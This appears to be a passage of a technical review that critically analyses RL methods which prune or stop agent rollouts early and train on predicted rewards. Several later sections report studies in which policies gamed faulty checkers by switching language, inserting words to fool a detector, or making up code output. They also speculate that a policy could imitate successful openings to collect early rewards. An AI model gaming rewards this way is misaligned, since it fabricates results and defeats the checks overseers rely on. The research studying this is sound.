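Weighting discards the prefix of every pruned rollout, even though the policy has already generated it. Value bootstrapping uses the prefix and puts an estimate in place of the missing remainder. The warning behind it comes from Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, who describe it as a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending. If an agent's task would have continued, its training target at the cut should include the value of the state it had reached:

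- at a real ending, target = r
- at a cut, target = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the last reward, s′ the state reached, V its estimated value and γ the discount factor. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The interface makes the same distinction by reporting "termination" and "truncation" as separate signals.

Pardo and colleagues illustrated the mistake with a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points. Each move lost a point, and training episodes ended after three moves. An agent that treated this limit as the end of the task learned to go to the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go to the 50-point goal from anywhere, even though many training episodes were too short to reach it. ESPO makes the same mistake by giving every stopped rollout a failure reward.

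They consider the method valid for any early stop, as long as the value estimates are reliable. A time limit makes reliable estimates easier to get because it cuts episodes regardless of how well they are going. A state that comes just before the cut in one episode may come early in another, so the training data can still include what follows it. A verifier that always prunes the same kinds of prefix removes the data on what follows them.

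Random survival can supply the missing evidence, and the two corrections work together. Let S be 1 if a rollout survives and 0 if it doesn't, and let V be the estimated value of its prefix at the check. The prefix can then get the reward

V + (S/p) × (r − V)

This reward averages r over the survival draw, however wrong V is. A bad value estimate makes it noisier but doesn't train the policy to avoid a good prefix. For a correct rollout with p = 0.2 and V = 0.7, the prefix gets a reward of 0.7 if the rollout is pruned and 2.2 if it survives, which averages 1. The standard deviation is 0.6, compared with 2 under weighting alone. Tokens after the check exist only in survivors, so they still need the weight of 1/p.

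### Sparing rollouts that broke off

Some methods accept a bias to protect good prefixes. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off roughly 40% of responses. A reward of zero gives these responses negative advantages, which may introduce bias according to the report, so it tests several ways to mask their influence on the update.

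*OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-sided version of this idea to agents that answer questions about images with search and image-editing tools. If an agent makes three tool errors in a row, the method treats the rollout as broken off and excludes everything after the failure from the update. The answer counts as wrong, but the rollout can still receive a small reward for the quality of its searches before the failure, and it still counts toward the group's mean and standard deviation. A positive advantage reinforces the prefix as usual, but the method sets a negative advantage to zero because the reasoning before the tools failed may have been sound.

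In 10,000 groups of sixteen rollouts, 47,978 rollouts (30%) ended unfinished. Of these, 91.8% had negative advantages, averaging −0.68, which the method set to zero. GRPO's advantages normally average zero within a group, and by these figures the change raises that average to about +0.19.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but consider it benign for two reasons. The first is that it comes mainly from the 8.2% of broken-off rollouts that keep a positive advantage, whose scores resemble those of good finished rollouts. But under their own formula, these rollouts keep the advantage they would have had anyway, so the whole bias comes from the other 91.8%. The second reason, that the ranking among finished rollouts does not change, is correct. However, the policy also isn't directly trained away from the actions that led to three errors in a row, so training does less to discourage those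 errors.

Accuracy nevertheless improved. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the average over three benchmarks was 67.6% with ordinary GRPO and 67.7% when training discarded broken-off rollouts. Ignoring only the text after the failure gave 69.1%, and also setting negative advantages to zero gave 71.8%. The gap between 67.7% and 71.8% is surprisingly large. If discarded rollouts still counted towards the group's mean, the two methods would differ only in the broken-off rollouts with positive advantages, about 2.5% of all rollouts in the larger count. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the gap is chance.

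The same rule could apply to rollouts that a verifier prunes. If the verifier prunes only failures and the method gives them a reward of zero, the finished rollouts would keep the advantages they have in the full group, whereas dropping the pruned rollouts would shift those advantages. The pruned prefixes would get no penalty, so the policy could not learn to avoid a good approach because the verifier wrongly pruned it, but it would still miss the reward for that approach.

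### Pruning duplicates instead of likely failures

A method can also prune a prefix because it resembles another. In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this during the tree search that generates training rollouts. They point out that a policy can express the same step in many ways, so a search may use much of its budget exploring paraphrases.

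The method averages the policy's hidden states over each prefix and maps the result into a curved space. Distances in this space grow rapidly towards the edge, which helps keep the many branches of a deep tree apart. At regular intervals, the search groups nearby unfinished prefixes into clusters, disables a fraction of each cluster, and continues with the rest. The total number of search steps stays the same, so pruning redirects computation instead of reducing it.

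This rule could protect an unusual solution that a verifier would underrate. If a tree contains six similar calculus prefixes and one geometric prefix, the six won't cause the geometric one to be pruned, however low its predicted chance of success. The risk is that similar prefixes can have different outcomes. A flipped sign may barely change the average hidden state but determine whether the answer is right.

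Xia and colleagues compared training with and without this pruning. With pruning, the training loss started slightly higher but fell faster and ended lower, and the score on AIME 2024 stayed higher. They show these results only as curves, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. They did not compare the method with removing the same number of prefixes at random, which would also free computation for other branches. They also did not count distinct solution methods, so the evidence that pruning broadened the search is indirect.

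Removing duplicates also changes what the policy learns. If the search cuts the six calculus prefixes to two and each remaining prefix leads to one rollout, geometry's share of the rollouts rises from one in seven to one in three. Giving each remaining calculus rollout a weight of 3 would restore the original balance if the search chose the two prefixes at random. The training objective of Xia and colleagues has no such weights, so it gives rare routes more influence than they would have in ordinary sampling. That may be useful if the aim is to explore new methods, but it differs from the objective that inverse-probability weighting preserves.

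## Precog-RM: stopping agent rollouts and training on the predicted outcome

Xia and colleagues' method prunes a prefix because it resembles others in the same search. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) uses resemblance to decide whether to finish a whole group of agent rollouts. If every rollout in a GRPO group has taken nearly the same actions so far, they will probably all earn the same reward, and the policy will learn nothing from them.

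This rule needs no learned verifier, so it is a useful comparison for Precog-RM, a verifier that predicts how each agent rollout will end. The prediction becomes the rollout's reward, so a wrong prediction can train the policy in the wrong direction. A mistake by ARRoL instead removes a training example, because ARRoL drops the rollouts it prunes.

### Stopping a group whose rollouts agree

Zhai and Wang tested their rule in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. Each group has eight rollouts of up to 30 actions. After action K, the method calculates the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one action sequence into the other for every pair of rollouts. It divides each number by the length of the longer sequence and averages over the 28 pairs. This average, d_K, is 0 if all the sequences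 are identical and 1 if no two have any actions in common.

With K = 10, if d_K is below 0.12, the method stops the group and leaves all eight rollouts out of the update. For example, if seven rollouts agree exactly and the eighth differs from them in four of its ten actions, seven pairs have a distance of 0.4 and the other 21 have a distance of 0. The average is 0.1, so the method stops the group.

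Zhai and Wang chose the threshold using 100 complete groups from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Of these, 25 contained only failures and 14 only successes. The rule would have stopped 17 of these 39 unanimous groups and 4 of the 61 mixed ones. These four mistakes would have removed 3.3% of the training signal, measured by the overall size of the advantages. Stopping a similar number of groups at random would have removed about 12%.

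All four mistakes came from tasks in which the agent has to find an object. Every rollout in the group searched the drawers in the same order, so the first ten actions matched, but only some of the rollouts later found the object.

In full training runs of 60 updates, the rule stopped about 18% of groups and cut the running time by 10.7%, averaged over four seeds. The share of rollouts with zero advantage fell from about 40% to 28% by the paper's main estimate, and to about 25% by its appendix measurements. On 50 unseen tasks, the final success rate was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both versions started at 39.5%, so ordinary training added only two points, and a test with so little learning could hardly show whether stopping groups does any harm.

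Zhai and Wang attribute the higher success rate to larger updates. GRPO averages the update over all rollouts, so rollouts with zero advantage shrink it. Removing them made the gradient 1.16 times as large, but it also increased the noise in the gradient by the same factor. The experiments also used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels most of a steady change in scale. Chance is a simpler explanation for the 2.5-point increase.

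### Comparing a rollout with earlier successes and failures

Precog-RM makes a separate prediction for each rollout. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán represent a rollout by the agent's actions and the environment's replies, leaving out the agent's private reasoning. A text encoder with fixed weights turns each action and reply into a vector of 3,072 numbers. A small two-layer transformer processes these vectors, and averaging its outputs gives one vector of 128 numbers for the whole rollout.

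To make predictions for a task, Precog-RM needs some finished rollouts of that task with known outcomes. It averages the vectors of the successes to get a success prototype and the vectors of the failures to get a failure prototype. If a new rollout's vector is at distance d₊ from the success prototype and d₋ from the failure prototype, its predicted probability of success is

p = exp(−d₊) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋))

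With distances of 1.0 and 2.4, for example, p is 0.80. Because p depends only on the difference between the distances, a rollout unlike anything seen before can still get a confident prediction if it is clearly closer to one prototype than to the other.

Training teaches the transformer to place successful and failed rollouts of the same task far apart. Each training round picks a task, builds the prototypes from four successes and four failures, and adjusts the transformer to classify other rollouts of that task correctly. Gill and colleagues cut those other rollouts at random points so that the transformer also learns to place unfinished rollouts, as it must during generation. A new task requires new prototypes but no further training.

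Precog-RM's transformer scores a rollout from the steps it contains, without information about their order. When Gill and colleagues added order information in a design test, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.814.

### Where the predictions hold

Gill and colleagues tested Precog-RM on three benchmarks, with rollouts from three policies. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, BFCLv3 requires sequences of function calls, and in AgentClinic the agent questions a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis. On finished rollouts of unseen tasks, with about 33 labeled rollouts per task, Precog-RM's AUC was 0.925 to 0.950 on τ²-Bench, 0.873 to 0.923 on BFCLv3 and 0.777 to 0.865 on AgentClinic.

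These figures compare rollouts of the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't inflate them, as happened with Li and colleagues' critic. Precog-RM also needs few labels. On τ²-Bench, its AUC was 0.871 with one labeled success and one labeled failure per task, and 0.926 with eight of each.

On AgentClinic, outcomes are hard to predict partly because of the task itself. Gill and colleagues took finished interviews and had the same policy make the final diagnosis ten more times. For 17% to 34% of the interviews, depending on the policy, three to seven of the ten new diagnoses were correct, so the outcome was still uncertain just before the last step. Even a verifier that predicted each interview's exact chance of success would reach an AUC of only 0.89 to 0.95.

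Precog-RM transfers fairly well to policies absent from its training data. Its average AUC was 0.795 when the training data came from one other policy and 0.835 when it came from two others, compared with about 0.86 when the data included the policy under test.

Precog-RM does not transfer to new benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, a version trained on BFCLv3 had an AUC of 0.763, while an untrained transformer with random weights reached 0.829. Trained versions also scored below the untrained one in every other test on an unfamiliar benchmark. A developer therefore needs rollouts from the same kind of task before pruning. The τ²-Bench version learned from about 11,000 rollouts, whereas one of the paper's ordinary GRPO runs generates 16,000, so collecting the initial rollouts is worthwhile only if several training runs share them.

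Predictions for unfinished rollouts are less accurate. Precog-RM scores the rollout after every step and stops it early if p rises above a threshold θ, predicting success, or falls below 1 − θ, predicting failure. On τ²-Bench with θ = 0.9, it stopped 45% of rollouts early, saved 20% of the steps, and predicted the outcome of the stopped rollouts correctly 84% of the time. With θ = 0.8, it stopped 69%, saved about twice as many steps, and was right 74% of the time. On AgentClinic, its accuracy was near chance at every threshold.

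Precog-RM is overconfident about prefixes. If its probabilities were accurate, at least 90% of its predictions would be right with θ = 0.9 and at least 80% with θ = 0.8. If all rollouts that finish get the right reward, about 7% of all rollouts would get the wrong one with θ = 0.9, and about 18% with θ = 0.8.

### Test scores and savings

When Precog-RM stops a rollout, it assigns a reward of 1 if it predicts success and 0 if it predicts failure. GRPO uses these rewards like any others. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also trains agents on scores for unfinished rollouts, but takes the scores from written rubrics.

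Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 74 retail tasks from τ²-Bench and tested it on 40 others. Each run had 50 batches of 20 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, and they ran each setting with three seeds. Some runs built the prototypes only from labeled rollouts that had already finished in the same run, so Precog-RM could not stop any rollouts until a task had produced both a success and a failure. Other runs started with 16 labeled rollouts per task from a larger Qwen model. In some settings, the first four rollouts of every group always ran to the end.

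| Source of labeled rollouts | θ | Rollouts that always finish, of 16 | Compute saved, % | Test pass@1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 16 | 0 | 35.0 ± 3.6 |
| Same run | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1 | 35.6 ± 2.1 |
| Same run | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3 | 32.2 ± 2.8 |
| Same run | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5 | 32.8 ± 6.1 |
| Same run | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0 | 30.8 ± 3.0 |
| Larger model | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3 | 31.9 ± 3.7 |
| Larger model | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0 | 28.3 ± 3.4 |

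The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three seeds. Compute is an estimate in FLOPs that covers generation, updates and the text encoder, but not the larger model's rollouts or Precog-RM's own training.

The paper's main claim is that Precog-RM saves up to 47.3% of the compute while performing comparably to the baseline, but it counts any result within one standard deviation as comparable, which is a weak standard. With three seeds per setting, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1-point drop runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5, so the experiment can't show whether performance fell, and a large loss remains possible. The model solved 20.8% of the test tasks before training. Relative to that starting point, the run that saved 47.3% of the compute achieved 78% of the improvement from ordinary training, and the run that saved 63.0% achieved 53%.

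No single comparison in the table is conclusive, but across the seven averages, Pass@1 falls by about one point for every 10% of compute saved. Chance would rarely produce such a regular decline.

A decline could still be worthwhile, since a developer could use the saved compute to train for longer. But halving the number of rollouts per task would also save about half the compute, without any wrong rewards, and Gill and colleagues did not compare Precog-RM with smaller groups. Starting fewer attempts can be hard to beat, as Mallappa found for early stopping at answer time.

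Besides wrong rewards, the decline may also come from missing training, because the policy learns nothing about the steps that would have followed when a rollout stops early. For example, a customer-service agent may need practice changing the order or issuing the refund at the end of a conversation, but stopped rollouts train it only on the opening.

### Whether predicted rewards bias the training

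Gill and colleagues conclude that predicted rewards do not bias the comparison within a group. They base this on the average training reward, which ended between 0.29 and 0.37 in the runs with early stopping and at 0.30 with ordinary GRPO.

But the training reward for every stopped rollout is a prediction, so if Precog-RM predicted success too often, the average reward would rise even if the policy got no better. On the test tasks, where every reward is a true outcome, most runs with early stopping scored below ordinary GRPO. Biased rewards would explain this combination of lower test scores and training rewards at or above the baseline at least as well as unbiased ones would.

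Before these runs, Gill and colleagues had replayed Precog-RM on finished rollouts from ordinary GRPO, where they knew the true outcomes. With θ = 0.8, the predictions lowered the average reward of a group by 0.04, which the team considered small enough to train without a correction. However, errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled, and the mean absolute error was 0.16 to 0.18, equivalent to two or three wrong rewards in a group of sixteen. The bias was smallest at θ = 0.9, but none of the training runs used a threshold above 0.8.

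Precog-RM can predict a group's average reward correctly and still push training in the wrong direction. Suppose a group has four successes that all used one approach and four failures that all used another. If Precog-RM predicts all eight outcomes wrongly, the average reward is unchanged, but the update makes the failed approach more likely and the successful one less likely. It therefore matters whether the errors fall evenly on all approaches.

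### Errors that fall evenly

Suppose every reward has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the agent did. An approach that succeeds with probability s then earns an average reward of

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = e + (1 − 2e)s

Subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes the constant e, leaving the difference between two approaches' success rates multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.1, approaches that succeed 60% and 30% of the time get average rewards of 0.58 and 0.34. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.24, but the better approach still gets the higher average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

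*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, gives the general form of the factor as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of failures the checker accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of successes it rejects. Learning should slow down while the factor is positive, stop when it is zero, and reverse when it is negative. According to the survey, this matches the results of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which trained a policy to write code while flipping the test results at set rates.

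Reward errors that are spread evenly often do little harm at moderate rates. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% when 10% of correct answers went unrewarded, and 46.8% when 10% of wrong answers were rewarded.

Other results in the survey are less reassuring. In one study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, a Llama model collapsed when flips affected 30% of the questions. False rewards are a bigger problem on hard tasks. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time and 10% of all rewards are wrong, about two thirds of the positive rewards go to failed attempts.

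### Errors that follow a strategy

Precog-RM probably makes more errors on some kinds of rollout than on others, because it predicts each rollout's outcome from its resemblance to earlier ones. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a refund to a different card. The agent can look up the account and the refund rules before it replies, which succeeds 60% of the time, or ask the customer for the details and act on the answers, which succeeds 30% of the time. The policy uses each approach half the time.

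Suppose also that the labeled rollouts come from a larger model that looks things up repeatedly only when it is stuck, so repeated look-ups appear mostly in its failed rollouts. Precog-RM ignores the order of the steps, so it can't distinguish early look-ups made in preparation from late ones made when the model is stuck, and it always predicts that the look-up route will fail. For simplicity, suppose it always predicts the asking route's outcome correctly.

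The table gives the average reward of each route. The last column is the average advantage of the look-up route before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Rewards | Look-up route | Asking route | Advantage of looking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| 30% wrong, spread evenly | 0.54 | 0.42 | +0.06 |
| 30% wrong, all on successful look-ups | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

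Both kinds of error affect 30% of the rewards. Errors spread evenly across the routes weaken the push towards the better route. Errors tied to the route reverse that push without weakening it, so the policy learns to avoid a route that works twice as often as the one it keeps.

By the time the policy uses look-ups in only 10% of its rollouts, its true success rate has fallen from 45% to 33%, but the usual measurements have improved. The average training reward has risen from 0.15 to 0.27, so the policy seems to be learning. The verifier also seems to be getting more accurate, because the share of wrong rewards has dropped from 30% to 6%. That share dropped because the policy now rarely takes the route that Precog-RM misjudges.

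New labels would not correct the mistake, because Precog-RM stops every look-up rollout before it can join the labeled set. A general correction for wrong rewards wouldn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. This restores the correct averages if the error rates are the same for all rollouts. In the refund example, it would apply the same formula to both routes' rewards and leave the asking route ahead.

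Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of this kind in a setting where they knew every true outcome. They trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums with several decimal numbers and deliberately built errors into the checker. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Both models still got better at arithmetic, but later than with a correct checker.

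The experiment shows that a policy stops producing whatever a checker consistently rejects. This did little harm here, because sums are no harder to do in Chinese. But in the refund example, an agent that stops doing look-ups has no equally good alternative.

False successes did more damage. When the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was instead "Certainly", which doesn't interfere with the arithmetic, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

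Precog-RM can make this kind of error too, because it stops predicted successes as well as predicted failures. A policy could learn to open a conversation the way successful rollouts usually begin and collect the full reward before it reaches the difficult part. ESPO can't reward a policy for this, because it always counts a stopped rollout as a failure.

It is unknown how much Precog-RM's errors depend on the agent's strategy. One could test this by sorting the replayed rollouts, whose true outcomes are known, by approach and checking whether accuracy differs between approaches to the same task. *Divergent Paths* already includes a method for grouping similar steps, which could help with the sorting. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of reward errors in agents, so the evidence on the effects of such errors comes mostly from mathematics and code.

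### Letting part of each group finish

As a safeguard, Gill and colleagues let some rollouts in each group finish regardless of what Precog-RM predicts. These rollouts get true rewards and supply labeled examples of routes that Precog-RM would otherwise always stop.

In the refund example, if a quarter of the rollouts always finish, the look-up route earns an average reward of 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.15. The asking route still earns 0.30, so the update continues to favour it, though with half the strength. In general, suppose a share f of rollouts always finishes, and Precog-RM rejects all the others on a route that succeeds with probability a. That route beats an accurately judged rival with success probability b only if

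f × a > b

With four forced completions in a group of sixteen, the policy can learn to prefer the rejected route if that route succeeds more than four times as often as its rival, even though Precog-RM never rates it higher. Otherwise, forced completions only slow the policy's shift away from that route, unless the new labels eventually correct Precog-RM's predictions.

The weighting from the previous section could remove the bias altogether. A rollout's place in the group is unrelated to its quality, so exempting the first four is equivalent to exempting four at random, and each rollout has a one in four chance of being exempt. Precog-RM can still record the prediction V at which it would have stopped an exempt rollout. That rollout's reward would then be V + 4(r − V), where r is the true outcome, while a stopped rollout would get V as before. Since V is 0 for the look-up route, an exempt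 rollout that succeeds would get 4 and every other look-up rollout would get 0. The average would be 0.60, the route's true success rate. As before, the weighting would make updates noisier.

Results from Egashira and colleagues suggest that occasional true rewards can offset some checker errors but not others. They alternated between the faulty checker and a correct one during training. Using the correct checker on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the run that had collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the behaviour that triggered the false rewards and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. These runs tested only false successes, so they don't show how many true rewards a policy would need to keep using a good route that the verifier always rejects.

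Precog-RM's results don't show a benefit from forced completions. The best score in the table, 35.6%, comes from a run that used them, but that run also had a strict threshold and saved only 10.1% of the compute. In the one pair of settings that differ only in whether they use forced completions, pass@1 was 32.2% with them and 32.8% without. The second figure has a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit. The loss of compute savings is clearer, with the saving falling from 35.5% without forced completions to 25.3% with them.

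Forced completions are also useful for measurement. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a true reward alongside the one used in training. The average outcome of the four exempt rollouts is such a reward, because it estimates the policy's success rate on the training tasks without using predictions. In the refund example, this average would fall from 0.45 to 0.33 while the overall training reward rose.

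## Contextual Early Reward: judging coding agents before they finish

Precog-RM stops a rollout only when its prediction has high confidence, so uncertain rollouts still finish and receive true rewards. Contextual Early Reward (CER), which Yao, Zeng and colleagues propose in *Before the Rollout Ends*, ends every training rollout by turn 40. A language model prompted to act as a judge scores the unfinished work against task-specific criteria, and the score replaces the test result. CER also works as a search method, in which the judge selects which unfinished attempts to continue.

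Yao and colleagues tested both uses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects. In each turn, the agent takes an action, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command, and sees the result. At the end it submits a patch, and tests determine whether the patch resolves the issue.

### Criteria drawn from past mistakes

The judge gives a prefix h a score r_k(h) between 0 and 1 on each criterion k, and each criterion has a weight w_k. The prefix's overall score is the weighted average:

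s(h) = (w₁r₁(h) + … + w_K r_K(h)) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Suppose the criteria for an issue are finding the root cause (weight 3), testing the fix (weight 2) and reproducing the bug (weight 1). An agent that has mostly explained the bug, tested nothing and reproduced the bug might score 0.75, 0 and 1. Its overall score is the weighted average, 3.25/6, or about 0.54.

This score need not equal the prefix's value. For search, it only has to rank the candidates for a single task correctly. In training, it can differ from the value by any constant shared by the whole group, because subtracting the group's mean removes that constant.

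In search, a language model writes up to six criteria per round after seeing all the competing continuations, so it can look for what distinguishes them. It also receives six lessons from past tasks. To produce the lessons, Yao and colleagues collected groups of past attempts in which some had succeeded and others had failed, but the judge had ranked fewer than half of the pairs of one success and one failure correctly. For each group, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model with access to the test results, wrote a lesson about which evidence to trust and when the advice applies. Yao and colleagues kept a lesson only if the judge then ranked the same group more accurately.

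The evaluation excluded lessons from the issue under test, but 51% to 60% of the retrieved lessons came from other issues in the same repository. A team that works on one codebase will have such lessons, but it is less clear how well CER would work on an unfamiliar codebase.

### The search loop

Each round of the search extends several parent prefixes. The policy generates eight continuations of up to 20 turns, divided evenly among the parents, and the judge scores them all. If some continuations tie, the model writes further criteria to separate them. The search then drops every continuation that scores below its parent, and the best of the others become parents in the next round. It keeps a few more in reserve in case every new continuation scores below its parent. After the last round, the policy finishes only the selected prefix.

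The reserve makes this search more forgiving than an ordinary beam search, but any continuation that scores below its parent is permanently discarded. An agent that has just undone its edits because it doubts its diagnosis could seem further from a solution. In a test on 100 issues, removing the discard rule lowered the average share solved from 67.0% to 65.5% with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, but raised it from 74.8% to 76.0% with Qwen 3.6 27B. Yao and colleagues explain that Qwen usually submits within two or three rounds, which leaves little chance to recover a pruned branch.

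Comparing sibling continuations helped most. When the model instead wrote criteria for one continuation at a time, the averages fell by 4.0 points for Nemotron and 3.0 for Qwen. Extending only one parent lowered the averages by about 2.3 points with either policy, and removing the tie-breaking criteria lowered them by less than one. With 100 issues, most of these effects amount to a few issues at each budget.

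### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The strongest baseline, Adaptive Rubrics, also writes criteria for each task, but it judges eight complete attempts. Yao and colleagues built it themselves and gave it no lessons from past tasks. In the table, the perfect chooser picks a successful attempt whenever any of the eight succeeded. Token counts are in millions per issue and include the judge's tokens.

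| Method | Nemotron, % solved | Tokens | Qwen, % solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random attempt | 58.6 | 3.15 | 64.5 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive Rubrics | 63.4 | 25.95 | 69.4 | 5.38 |
| CER, 20 turns | 64.8 | 3.96 | 68.6 | 1.89 |
| CER, 40 turns | 65.2 | 6.28 | 70.2 | 3.99 |
| CER, 60 turns | 67.6 | 9.14 | 71.4 | 5.01 |
| CER, 80 turns | 67.6 | 11.22 | 71.0 | 5.34 |
| Perfect chooser | 76.2 | 25.19 | 78.6 | 5.11 |

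A search that selected prefixes at random would succeed about as often as the random attempt, so CER's lead of up to 9.0 points with Nemotron and 6.9 with Qwen comes from the judge's choices. The 20-turn setting with Nemotron is particularly efficient, gaining 6.2 points for 26% more tokens than one attempt.

Yao and colleagues report that CER exceeds the best baseline with 15.3% of its tokens on Nemotron and 74.2% on Qwen. But Adaptive Rubrics does almost as well with four complete attempts, solving 63.0% of tasks on Nemotron and 69.2% on Qwen, and four attempts should use about half as many tokens as eight. Compared with four attempts, 20-turn CER still needs less than a third of the tokens on Nemotron. On Qwen, 40-turn CER would use about 50% more tokens for a gain of one percentage point.

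Contextual Early Reward solves 21 more of the 500 issues than Adaptive Rubrics with Nemotron and 10 more with Qwen, at the best of four budgets. These results have no error bars because repeating the whole search would have taken too much compute.

Many of the prefixes were also already finished. At turn 60, where Qwen scored best, all the candidates were still unfinished on only 17 of the 500 issues, so that result mostly reflects choosing among completed patches. Yao and colleagues therefore give separate results for issues on which no candidate had submitted. With Nemotron, CER solved 62.9% of these at turn 20 and 56.2% at turn 40, against 61.1% and 54.0% for Adaptive Rubrics. With Qwen, CER was behind at turn 20 (63.7% against 64.8%) and ahead at turn 40 (49.0% against 46.9%). Each of these differences amounts to between two and eight issues. But Adaptive Rubrics judged complete attempts,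 so even a tie would favour judging early.

The lessons can also lower the solve rate. On the 100-issue subset, Qwen solved 73% to 76% with lessons from its own past runs, 71% to 73% with none, and 67% to 70% with lessons from Nemotron's runs. Nemotron, the weaker policy on this benchmark, gained one or two points from Qwen's lessons.

### The gap to the perfect chooser

With Nemotron, the perfect chooser solves 43 more issues than CER does, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The perfect chooser selected from the eight independent attempts that the baselines judged, whereas CER generated its own candidates by branching. The difference therefore doesn't show how many correct solutions CER's judge discarded. On some of the issues CER missed, it may never have had a promising prefix to choose. CER may also have solved some issues that all eight independent attempts failed, in which case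 it missed more than 43 of the issues that the perfect chooser solved.

Adaptive Rubrics chose among the same eight attempts, so for that method the gap does measure lost solutions. It missed an available solution on 64 issues with Nemotron and 46 with Qwen, even though it could read every attempt to the end.

A perfect chooser uses the outcome of each attempt, while the best possible judge of prefixes can use only their values. If eight prefixes each have a value of 0.5 and all are finished, at least one will succeed 99.6% of the time. The judge must pick one prefix to finish, and it will succeed half the time. Part of the gap between CER and a perfect chooser may therefore be impossible to close at turn 60. Yao and colleagues did not finish the prefixes that the search pruned, so we don't know how many were wrongly rejected.

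### Training on the judge's score

In training, CER stops every rollout at turn 40, unless it submits earlier, instead of pruning the weaker ones. A rollout that the judge underrates gets a low reward. The policy is Qwen 3.5 9B. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol compares past rollouts of each task with their test results and writes at most six scoring criteria, and a search procedure adjusts the criteria's weights to match those results. During training, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scores new rollouts in groups of eight. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. If the judge can't distinguish the rollouts, or their scores are too close, the method discards the group and samples another.

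The main comparison is with TMax, an existing training recipe that runs every rollout to the end and rewards it according to the share of tests it passes. A second control, TMax-40, also finishes every rollout but updates the policy only on the first 40 turns. Yao and colleagues split the benchmark in three ways, each with 250 training, 50 validation and 200 test issues.

| Training | Test issues solved, % |
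|---|---|
| None | 44.5 ± 0.8 |
| TMax | 49.7 ± 1.1 |
| TMax-40 | 49.8 ± 0.8 |
| CER | 51.6 ± 0.9 |

Counting the judge's tokens, CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training than TMax. TMax-40 matched TMax, so leaving the later turns out of the update did no measurable harm here. CER's lead therefore seems to come from the judge's reward, though it could be chance.

CER led by 3.0 points on one split and by an average of a little over one point on the other two. These leads may be due to chance, because the intervals cover only repeated tests of the same trained models, not variation between training runs.

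The small training set may also favour CER. The original TMax used 14,600 synthetic tasks, but here it had 250 and stopped improving early. When tasks are scarce, a graded score can provide more training signal from each group. TMax discarded 34.3% of its groups because all eight rewards were equal, while CER discarded 9.9%. With thousands of tasks, a model trained on full rollouts might keep improving, and CER would need criteria for every new task.

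Producing those criteria takes a lot of compute, which the 52.7% saving leaves out. Developers first have to run rollouts of each training task to the end and test them, and GPT-5.6 Sol then makes three passes over them. The training plot appears to number its checkpoints by trained groups. If so, the saving applies after 384 groups, or about 3,100 rollouts. Even eight earlier rollouts for each of 250 tasks would add 2,000 full-length rollouts and use up most of the saving. Yao and colleagues answer that developers can reuse the criteria, so the extra compute matters less with each further training run.

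On one split, they also varied the stopping point. The policy solved 44.6% of test issues before training, and 48.1% after training with a 10-turn limit, 48.3% with 20, 49.8% with 30 and 52.7% with 40. In a sample of 500 rollouts, the agent typically made its first edit at turn 22 and began testing it at turn 28. Training with the 10-turn limit therefore improved the policy even though the judge was mostly scoring how the agent explored the code.

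### When the judge and the tests disagree

Yao and colleagues let the stopped rollouts finish for later analysis, so they could compare the judge's scores with the test results. In 21,938 pairs of rollouts for the same task with different test results, the judge had scored the better rollout higher 60.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Before training, the criteria had reached 72.9% on pairs not used to adjust their weights, but those pairs came from the same past rollouts as the pairs that were used.

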